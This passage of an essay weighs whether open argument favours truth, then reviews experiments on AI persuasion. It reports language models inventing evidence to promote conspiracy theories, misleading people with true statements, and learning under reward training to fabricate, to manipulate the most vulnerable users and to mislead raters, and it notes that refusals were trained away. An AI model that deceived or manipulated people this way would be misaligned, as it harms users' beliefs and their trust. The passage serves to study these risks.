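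Another of Benquo's readers, fiddler, used a vaccine trial to explain why such stories are weak evidence. Some volunteers were mistakenly given a half dose before their full dose, and they seemed better protected than those who received two full doses. Suppose this result leaves a 32% chance that the smaller first dose really helps. If scientists then think of a biological explanation, the chance rises only to 34%, because they would probably have found an explanation for a fluke too. If they had proposed the explanation before the trial, the chance would now be 82%. Fiddler suspected that the idea that accuracy falls with effort was likewise devised to explain the manioc story. If so, the story gives the idea little support.

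In *Highlights*, another reader describes an experiment that provides more direct evidence. Successive generations of volunteers tried to improve a simple physical device, and the design got better over time. Students of physics and engineering did no better than anyone else. In one version, volunteers could leave a short note explaining their theory of what worked. The notes did not help and sometimes made things worse, because they narrowed what the next generation tried. Here an explanation could mislead people even though everyone wanted the same result.

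### When to ignore a convincing argument

People who can't tell good arguments from bad ones may be wise not to act on either. Alexander made this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which won him back. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks. Their theories contradicted one another, so some had to be false, yet all of them seemed practically proven. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

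If a person finds false arguments in some field as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a convincing argument should not change their mind. Ignoring the argument completely is right only when the ratio is exactly 1, but a slightly higher ratio makes little difference when a claim starts out improbable, as fringe theories do.

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He thought less educated people need this defence more, because otherwise any smooth talker could argue them into anything. Doctors use a version of it when they ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, and wait for experts to review all the evidence.

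Ignoring arguments protects true and false beliefs alike. A person whose friends all believe in astrology will find the claim that it doesn't work "weird" and dismiss it. Alexander suggested that people without this defence are more likely to become terrorists or follow cranks, but that only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

Highly educated people can also go badly wrong. A law student who commented on the essay had studied *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Nearly everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenter, a conservative Catholic named Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he had a better argument or just refused to accept a bad one.

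### Violence and persecution

Alexander had called violence symmetric. Davis Kingsley argued in the LessWrong post *Asymmetric Weapons Aren't Always on Your Side* that violence favours the worse side, because fascists are better at it than their opponents. He added that people try to move a conflict to wherever they are strong, often without realising it. For example, people who stay calm under pressure benefit from rules against showing emotion.

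Some commenters objected that the fascists lost the Second World War. Kingsley had anticipated this, and argued that beating them took a war of unprecedented scale and that they gained a lot of ground first. His critics answered that the Allies' factories and armies weren't a matter of luck, since a side needs widespread cooperation to build either. But cooperation is a poor guide to whether a side is good since, as another commenter noted, American industry depended partly on land taken from Native Americans.

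One critic argued that if violence favoured the bad, thousands of years of conquest would have eliminated goodness. That would follow only if nothing replaced the goodness that violence destroyed, and persuasion may replace it. The same discussion suggested a more limited conclusion, that whom violence favours depends on who organises it and under what rules. Street fighting favours the physically strong, so women who pepper-spray men for catcalling them may lose out if such disputes become violent more often. But a police force that most people support can protect the weak from the strong.

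In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill rejected Samuel Johnson's claim that persecution is a test which truth always passes. Mill called it "idle sentimentality" to think that truth is naturally better than error at surviving the dungeon and the stake. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities crushed it every time. He argued that persecution failed only when the heretics were too numerous to suppress, and that Christianity survived in the Roman Empire because the persecutions were short and far apart.

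Mill's examples are religious doctrines whose truth people still dispute, so they show that persecution can stop an opinion from spreading, but not that any opinion it stopped was true. That is enough for his argument, because he thought people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment will usually stop either from spreading.

He placed his hope in rediscovery. Persecutors may wipe out a true opinion several times, but other people will keep finding it again until it appears at a time when it can grow too strong to suppress. If each reappearance independently has a 10% chance of surviving, the opinion has an 88% chance of surviving at least once in twenty reappearances. Rediscovery favours truth only if people rediscover truths more often than they reinvent the same errors. That seems likely when the evidence stays available, but less so when the errors come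 naturally to everyone. The process may also take centuries, which is too long for people who have to decide now.

Mill worried about milder penalties too. In the England of his day, people who feared losing their livelihood disguised unpopular opinions instead of abandoning them. The public never heard those opinions properly debated, so even opinions that a fair debate would have refuted survived.

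### What decides the direction

Alexander ended his 2019 essay by defending rationality, which he described as the art of reasoning correctly. He thought people could be rational without justifying every habit in words. He advised them to understand a tradition before dropping it and to test changes on a small scale, but still to improve traditions that seem obsolete. He also wanted gentler competition between ideas. For example, the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun at first explained less than its rival, and astronomers could improve it only because others tolerated it for long enough.

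Whether open argument helps depends partly on the judge. She must be able to tell sound arguments from merely fluent ones, or know that she can't and rely on someone who can. Even a good judge may fail if an argument contains a false step that nobody can feasibly find, which is also a problem for debate between AI systems. She also needs enough time to consider more than the easy arguments. When a decision's consequences are slow to appear, as with manioc, she needs records that go back far enough to show them.

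The format has to leave time for the longer argument, give some weight to harms that people can feel but not explain, and let dissenters speak without losing their jobs. Alexander warned that more debate can make matters worse if these other conditions don't improve. For example, doubling the number of televised exchanges about politicians' pay would double how often the slogan is repeated, but each exchange would still be too short for the explanation.

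## Whether AI persuaders do better with true claims

Three teams have measured how much better AI persuaders do with true claims, in experiments with thousands of people, and found that language models persuade well whether they argue for true claims or false ones. Arguing for the truth gives a model little or no advantage with people who start out unsure. But models have noticeably more trouble talking people out of a right answer that they hold firmly.

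### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the idea that the Moon landings were a hoax. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each of them then discussed the theory by text with a language model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants sent four or five messages on average and then rated the theory again.

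The theories stood in for false claims. An automated fact-check classed 91% of them as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the truth. The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides their view of the theory. This made the comparison fairer but limits the results to people without firm opinions.

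The persuader in Study 1 was a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained further to remove nearly all its refusals. It was instructed to argue as a confident expert and was allowed to invent evidence. Average belief started at about 55, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points in favour of the conspiracy side to 1 point in favour of the truth, so any average truth advantage was probably tiny.

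Study 2 used GPT-4o as OpenAI released it, with its normal safety training. That training made no visible difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against one. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it, and the participant finished 99% confident.

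To measure how often the models made false claims, Costello and colleagues split the conversations into separate factual claims and had an AI system with web access score the accuracy of each one out of 100. They counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. The table includes Study 3, in which the model had instructions to be accurate.

| Study | Rise in belief, arguing for the theory | Fall in belief, arguing against it | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
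|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model in Study 2 promoted a theory, its claims were false five times as often as when it debunked one, yet it was almost as persuasive. It would have persuaded people less if they could reliably spot invented evidence.

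Participants also had a higher opinion of the model that misled them. In Study 1 they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking model. They also found it more informative and collaborative, and rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after conversations with either model, but more after the misleading ones. One likely reason for these differences is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgment while the other model confirmed it.

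The ratings in Study 2 were similar. However, a pooled comparison later in the paper reports that participants rated the debunking model higher, and Costello and colleagues do not explain the conflict. The detailed results for the first two studies are safer evidence of how people rated GPT-4o, because they agree with the paper's abstract and discussion.

### Results that favoured the truth

Debunking and promotion shifted belief by similar amounts on average, but debunking produced more large shifts. In Study 1, debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promoting a theory shifted only 7% that far. Promotion convinced many people that their theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

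The rating scale may account for part of this. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. Because the average starting point was 55, more participants probably had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the data.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the second rating, the researchers told every participant in the pro-conspiracy group that the AI might have misled them, and another model rebutted the first one's false claims in detail. Participants then rated the theory a third time. In Study 1 the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it almost 6 points below where it had started. In Study 2 belief ended about 3 points below its starting level, and the participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals finished at 10%.

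This is weaker evidence for a truth advantage than it seems, because the experiments did not include the reverse test. If researchers had told people that an accurate debunking was deceptive, and had a second model attack it point by point, they might have reversed its effect too. Outside an experiment, few people who talk to a dishonest AI system will receive a warning and a rebuttal based on the full transcript.

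The sharpest difference appeared in Study 4, which looked at what people would say in public. Its 1,272 participants wrote two mock social media posts about their theory, one before the conversation and one after, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Five language models scored every post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers subtracted 50 from the stance and multiplied the result by the chance of sharing. A post with a stance of 80 that its writer was 50% likely to share would count as +15.

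Debunking had a large effect on these scores, while promoting a theory had little effect. People may hesitate to endorse a conspiracy theory in public even after an AI system has partly convinced them of it. If that is the reason, the advantage of true claims here comes from social embarrassment, which would be weaker in a group whose members already believe the theory. The posts were also imaginary, so nobody risked real embarrassment or gained real approval.

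### Requiring the model to be accurate

For Study 3, Costello and colleagues took the standard GPT-4o from Study 2 and changed only its instructions. They removed the permission to invent evidence and added a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in pro-conspiracy conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief after those conversations shrank by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly different from its effect in Study 2. The truth advantage was therefore about 6 points, compared with almost none in Study 2.

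The same instruction applied to both sides, but it handicapped only the side that had depended on fabrication. This shows how a neutrally worded rule can have an asymmetric effect.

The 818 participants in Study 3 were recruited separately and were about eleven years younger on average than those in Study 2. The comparison between the two studies is therefore not randomised. But Study 3 did randomly assign which side each participant heard, and debunking worked about as well as before, so the age difference probably doesn't explain the result.

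The constraint worked partly by making the model change sides. An earlier version of the paper, which covered the first three studies, reported that the constrained model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. Participants in those conversations ended up believing the theory about 14 points less. The constraint also made the model less persuasive when it did keep arguing for the theory.

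Some of the effect survived because a persuader can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a model is asked to convince someone that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer. It can truthfully say that the companies profit from existing treatments and that firms have sometimes concealed unfavourable trial results. If it leaves out the many independent laboratories that would publish a cure, the listener may come to believe the false claim. Costello and colleagues concluded that the constrained model was misleading people in this way, which is known as paltering.

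According to the earlier version of the paper, promotion still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies, even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. The truth constraint resembles the law against false advertising in Milgrom's model, which fully protects a buyer only if she is suspicious of what the salesman leaves out. Misleading people with true statements is also hard to police, because a fact-checker who checks each statement separately will find nothing to correct.

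In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested whether newer models would agree to mislead people. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, each with its developer's default safety settings. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. Only GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Across the models they tested, the researchers found no consistent truth advantage.

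The main analysis in Study 4 counted every conversation, including those in which the model refused. A refusal to promote a falsehood therefore increases the measured truth advantage, even though nobody has heard a false argument and rejected it. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can release a capable model that declines to promote falsehoods, but not that people would have resisted GPT-5.2 if it had tried to persuade them of one.

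The two safeguards differ in who can remove them. Anyone who writes a model's system prompt can leave out the truth constraint, and a propagandist would, so Costello and colleagues called the constraint a proof of concept and not a robust defence. Refusals learned in training stay in place whatever the prompt contains, unless someone finds a way around them. But FAR.AI's version of GPT-4o shows that further training can remove refusals too.

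### Questions with known answers

Conspiracy theories are emotionally charged, and researchers can seldom prove to a participant that one is false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using puzzles. One puzzle was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). There were 30 questions, each with two possible answers. Half were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general knowledge. Students who tried them in advance got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

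Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer, from 0% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, which was the main test, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer.

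The adviser in Experiment 1 was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had permission to lie. The 123 participants were students, and they felt very unsure about the test question, with an average confidence of 21%. GPT-4.5 persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the right answer was easier to argue for. The participants' accuracy on the test question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

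#### Feedback and reputation

After each conversation in Experiment 1, the researchers revealed the right answer, so the adviser's record could affect its influence. On the test question, an adviser that had been right all four times succeeded 95% of the time, one that had been right twice succeeded 80% of the time, and one that had been wrong all four times still succeeded 61% of the time.

In Experiment 2, with 128 students, the researchers revealed nothing, and the success rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so a perfect record helped no more than a hopeless one. False claims damage a reputation only if people find out about them. People often consult AI systems about things they don't know, and the consequences of financial or medical advice may take years to appear.

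The truth advantage was different in the earlier conversations of Experiment 2, which were about answers that participants felt sure of, some right and some wrong. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, it changed people's minds 88% of the time when it argued for the truth and only 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Many participants therefore recognised a bad argument when they already felt sure of the right answer. Yet they didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable, and they went on to follow it on the question they knew least about.

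#### Conversations and bare hints

In Experiment 3, the model had a harder task. The 420 participants, again students, were each tested on the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with it, as before, while others saw only a one-line hint in which the AI assistant named an answer without giving reasons.

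Conversations led 42% of people to abandon their correct answer, while hints led 17% to do so. Feedback again made a large difference. The adviser succeeded in 21% of conversations when people had learned that it was wrong on the first four questions, and in 48% when nobody had told them.

The first four questions allow a comparison between true and false claims. In conversations without feedback, the model changed people's minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, where it merely asserted an answer, the figures were 25% and 32%, so the truth had no advantage. This contrast is the best support in these experiments for Alexander's view that an exchange of reasons favours the truth. In a conversation, the model has to defend a false claim against questions, and some false claims are hard to defend without contradiction.

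A weakness of this comparison is that each adviser was either right on all four early questions or wrong on all four, so every true argument came from an adviser with a good record. On the first question, the gap in conversations without feedback was only six percentage points (65% against 59%). But good records probably don't explain the larger gap that appeared later, because the adviser's record made no significant difference on the test question when people received no feedback.

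#### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The researchers recruited both the advisers and the people they advised online. Participants were about 90% confident in their original answer to the test question. Human advisers changed participants' minds 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 did so 78% and 63% of the time, and the difference between those rates fell just short of statistical significance. Arguing for the truth seemed to help human advisers more than it helped GPT-5, but chance could explain that contrast too.

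Jones and colleagues suggested that people find it hard to argue for something they believe is false. On the test question, advisers who had to argue against their own answer succeeded 74% of the time when the new answer was true and 26% of the time when it was false. When they defended their own answer, they succeeded 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false. This seems to be less difficult for a language model.

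Human advisers also made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending a true answer. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 made false statements in only about 5% of such conversations, but in 96% of those in which it had to defend a wrong answer. The models in these experiments were allowed to lie, and they hardly ever misled people without also telling them something false. Models seem to palter, or mislead people with true statements, when they have to persuade and may not lie.

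Two researchers who labelled a sample of the conversations agreed well on which contained false statements, but poorly on which contained misleading statements. If trained readers with a full transcript disagree about what is misleading, a user in the middle of a conversation will probably have trouble noticing misleading statements.

#### How the advantage grows with confidence

Jones and colleagues then combined the results of all four experiments, leaving out conversations in which the adviser's record was tied to whether it was now telling the truth. The models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% of the time with false ones. The gap depended on how confident the participant had been at the start.

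| Participant's initial confidence | Success arguing for the truth | Success arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

These figures come from a statistical model fitted to the data. The AI models talked most people out of a correct answer even when those people were 90% confident in it. True claims had an advantage because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade, while those who were confidently wrong were almost as easy to correct as anyone else.

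Participants' confidence was a poor guide to the truth, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Knowing why their answer was right seems to have protected people from false arguments. Someone who understands the balloon puzzle has a reason that a false argument must overcome, while a good explanation can expose the worse reason behind a confident wrong answer. Participants who liked effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were not.

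### Models against paid human persuaders

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so some may have had little reason to resist persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were arguing for.

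In the main study, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI system, and might or might not be helpful. A follow-up study used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

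| Persuader | Correct answers when working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it told the truth, and harmed them more when it lied. Liu and colleagues also reported that quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, which looks like a very large advantage for the truth.

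Most of that gap does not come from persuasion. The researchers did not record people's answers before the conversation, so many of those who agreed with a truthful persuader would have given the right answer anyway. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time, so a persuader who said nothing would have scored about 70% when assigned the right answer and 30% when assigned a wrong one. Claude scored about 18 percentage points above these baselines when it was truthful and 16 when it was deceptive.

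The accuracy figures in the table are slightly different, with a gain of 12.2 points from truthful persuasion and a loss of 15.1 from deception. Anyone who agrees with a truthful persuader has answered correctly, so the 88.6% and the 82.4% ought to match, and the paper's main text does not explain why they differ. Claude's influence was about equally strong in each direction in both sets of figures, with truth slightly ahead in one and slightly behind in the other.

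Claude beat the human persuaders by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong answers and by 3.5 points when arguing for right ones. DeepSeek did significantly better than humans only with wrong answers, though the human figures came from the earlier study. As in the experiment with GPT-5, being right seems to have helped the models persuade less than it helped the people.

Liu and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation. Claude wrote about 70 words per conversation, while human persuaders wrote 14, and it made heavier use of words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Persuaders who used more of these words won more agreement, and this accounted for part of Claude's lead over humans. The analysis was exploratory and can't prove that the wording caused the agreement. If it did, expressing certainty is a clear example of a symmetric tool, because a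 persuader can sound equally certain about true and false claims.

The models' lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. Claude's lead started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mainly because of the questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers agreed with Claude 72.6% of the time before it argued against something they firmly and correctly believed, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Agreement with human persuaders fell by almost nothing in the same situation.

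### Why the results differ

The listeners' initial confidence explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated a theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, where 50 meant complete uncertainty. A rating of 75, halfway between uncertainty and certainty, corresponds roughly to 50% on Jones and colleagues' scale. Everyone in the conspiracy studies therefore started in the range where the puzzle experiments found a truth advantage of about one point or less.

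Some of the quiz takers knew the answers and others were guessing. Suppose 40% of them know the answer to a question and never change their minds, while the other 60% guess and are right half the time. Together they will be right 70% of the time, as the people working alone were. Now suppose a persuader can shift the guessers' accuracy by 13 percentage points in either direction. Overall accuracy will rise or fall by about 7.8 points, which is what the paid human persuaders achieved in each direction.

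This imaginary persuader gains nothing from being right, but it appears to do much better with true claims if success is measured as the share of opposing answers it changes. With a true claim, it corrects 7.8 of the 30 answers in every 100 that would have been wrong, or 26%. With a false claim, it changes 7.8 of the 70 that would have been right, or 11%. This apparent advantage comes entirely from the resistance of people who already knew the answer. Jones and colleagues counted only cases in which the adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer, so their method picks up this resistance. Liu and colleagues compared average changes in accuracy, which largely hides it.

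The findings also conflict on whether people can learn to distrust a model without being told that it was wrong. Liu and colleagues concluded that quiz takers grew wary after noticing the model's errors on questions they knew. In the puzzle experiments, people without feedback followed a consistently wrong adviser as readily as a consistently right one. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Quiz takers were usually right, so a persuader who disagreed with them was probably wrong. For the early puzzle questions, Jones and colleagues chose ones that each participant had answered wrongly half the time, so disagreement didn't indicate whether the adviser was wrong.

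Some of the truth advantage comes from the persuader's behaviour rather than the listener's judgment. In the puzzle experiments, the models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they were defending a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they were defending a true one. Almost half of the concessions concerned a single puzzle, which asks when a jar was half full if the sourdough in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The false answer, day 5, is hard to defend. When Jones and colleagues excluded conversations with concessions, the overall truth advantage shrank and was no longer quite significant, although the effect of confidence remained.

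Another possible explanation is that models argue better for whatever answer their training has led them to give. Language models can usually answer these puzzles correctly, so a model defending the truth was usually defending the answer it would have given anyway. If so, the advantage would vanish on questions where the training data are wrong, or where a developer has deliberately trained the model to give a false answer. Human advisers provide some evidence against this explanation, because they were as successful with true answers they had originally got wrong as with those they had got right.

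Concessions also depend on the model, and all of them came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although by then the researchers had dropped six puzzles on which models often gave up, including the sourdough one. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a false answer. A model that follows its instructions more reliably will defend a falsehood for longer, so this part of the truth advantage may disappear as models improve.

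## What happens when models are trained to win people over

In those experiments, researchers told the models which side to argue for. A developer can also train a model to be persuasive by rewarding it when it convinces or pleases people. Many chatbots learn their usual way of talking through similar training.

### Approval as a referee

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard is therefore human approval, or an imitation of it. No step checks answers against the facts, so accuracy affects the reward only when raters can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

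*The Polite Liar* (2025) concludes that such training favours neither truth nor falsehood, because "truth carries no gradient" in the rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) likewise reports that training on human feedback made language models more indifferent to truth. But approval is not fully symmetric. Raters catch some errors, which favours the truth, while a model that is free to invent things has more claims to choose from, which favours falsehood. For example, an honest seller of a vacuum cleaner that lasts five years can promise five years, while a dishonest seller can promise whatever number sells best.

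Suppose an honest sales pitch convinces 50% of customers. An embellished pitch convinces 60% of the customers who don't notice the lie and none of those who do. The embellished pitch sells more as long as fewer than one customer in six notices the lie, and training that rewards sales will then make the model lie more often, although nobody asked for lies. If more than one in six notice, the same training will make the model more honest.

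### What makes an AI persuader more effective

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far developers can increase a model's persuasiveness and how this affects its accuracy. The three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to move them towards a set position, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. An AI system with web access then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

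The researchers used two kinds of extra training. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to change their opinion most.

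| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The reward model made a small Llama model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped the leading commercial models less, adding 0.6 points on average. Personalisation, which meant telling the model about the participant's opinions and sometimes their age, gender and politics, added only 0.4 points on average, and no version of it added more than one point.

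Prompting mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This supports Alexander's view that facts can persuade, but many of the claims were inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

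Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt and training. They picked the most persuasive combinations using one part of the data and measured their effect in another. It was 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition. In the accepted manuscript, 30.0% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate (29.7% in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues), compared with 16.0% on average. The number of claims per conversation also rose, from 5.6 to 22.5. A typical conversation therefore contained about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

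#### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Persuasion and inaccuracy rose together, but this doesn't show that the false claims changed people's minds. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, while persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. A model that makes many claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

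However, the fabrication test was weak, because an increase of 2.5 percentage points means less than one extra false claim even in a conversation with 25 claims. The topics also matter, since a persuader can find plenty of true evidence for most political positions. There is little evidence for a conspiracy theory, which may be why Costello and colleagues' truth constraint removed so much of the effect of promoting one.

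### Rewarding belief, sales and votes

Unlike choosing among a model's replies, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on fabrication in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so anything a model added to it was a fabrication. One model played the prosecutor, and another played a juror who reported the probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

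Against a stubborn juror who started at a probability of 10%, two small Qwen models raised that probability by 49 and 37 percentage points before training and by 86 after it. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models fabricated less with a juror who started at 50%, perhaps because honest arguments were more often enough. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which had not been part of their training.

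Wei and colleagues compared 42 strategies across 8,800 conversations. Misrepresentation and false information were among those most strongly linked to a change in the juror's belief, but so was logical argument. The reward did not depend on which of these the model used, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn.

A model may also fabricate without recognising it. As training went on, the models became worse at identifying which of their own claims had no basis in the evidence. After the researchers trained them to spot fabrications, they did so almost perfectly but still used dishonest and coercive strategies as often as before. Instructions that listed the forbidden strategies helped at first, but the effect faded during training.

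Penalizing misleading or coercive strategies worked better. An auditing model looked for them and reduced the prosecutor's reward for each one it found. This cut their number by more than half, but the models also gained much less persuasive power than without the penalty. The best compromise was to train the models on clean examples from a stronger model first and then apply the penalty. The same AI model served as both juror and auditor, so the experiment only tested how models learn to persuade that particular judge, and people might have been more or less suspicious of the fabrications.

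#### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used rewards closer to commercial ones. Two small models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who chose between competing versions. The models learned to imitate the winning versions and, in a second method, also to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked their messages for false claims. The results below are for the second method.

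| Messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation given in the abstract is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

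The results were mixed. Llama's social media posts became more popular with the simulated audience and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won only 50.5% of contests against the untrained version, so the model gained almost nothing from the extra falsehoods. El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and they preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. This confirms the training worked on a human audience, but it doesn't show that people liked the false claims.

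A model that can tell its judges apart may also learn to deceive the few who are easiest to fool, even if most would catch a lie. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated approval from users, such as a thumbs up. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

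### Raters who could not see the evidence

The best-known evidence that ordinary approval training misleads human raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

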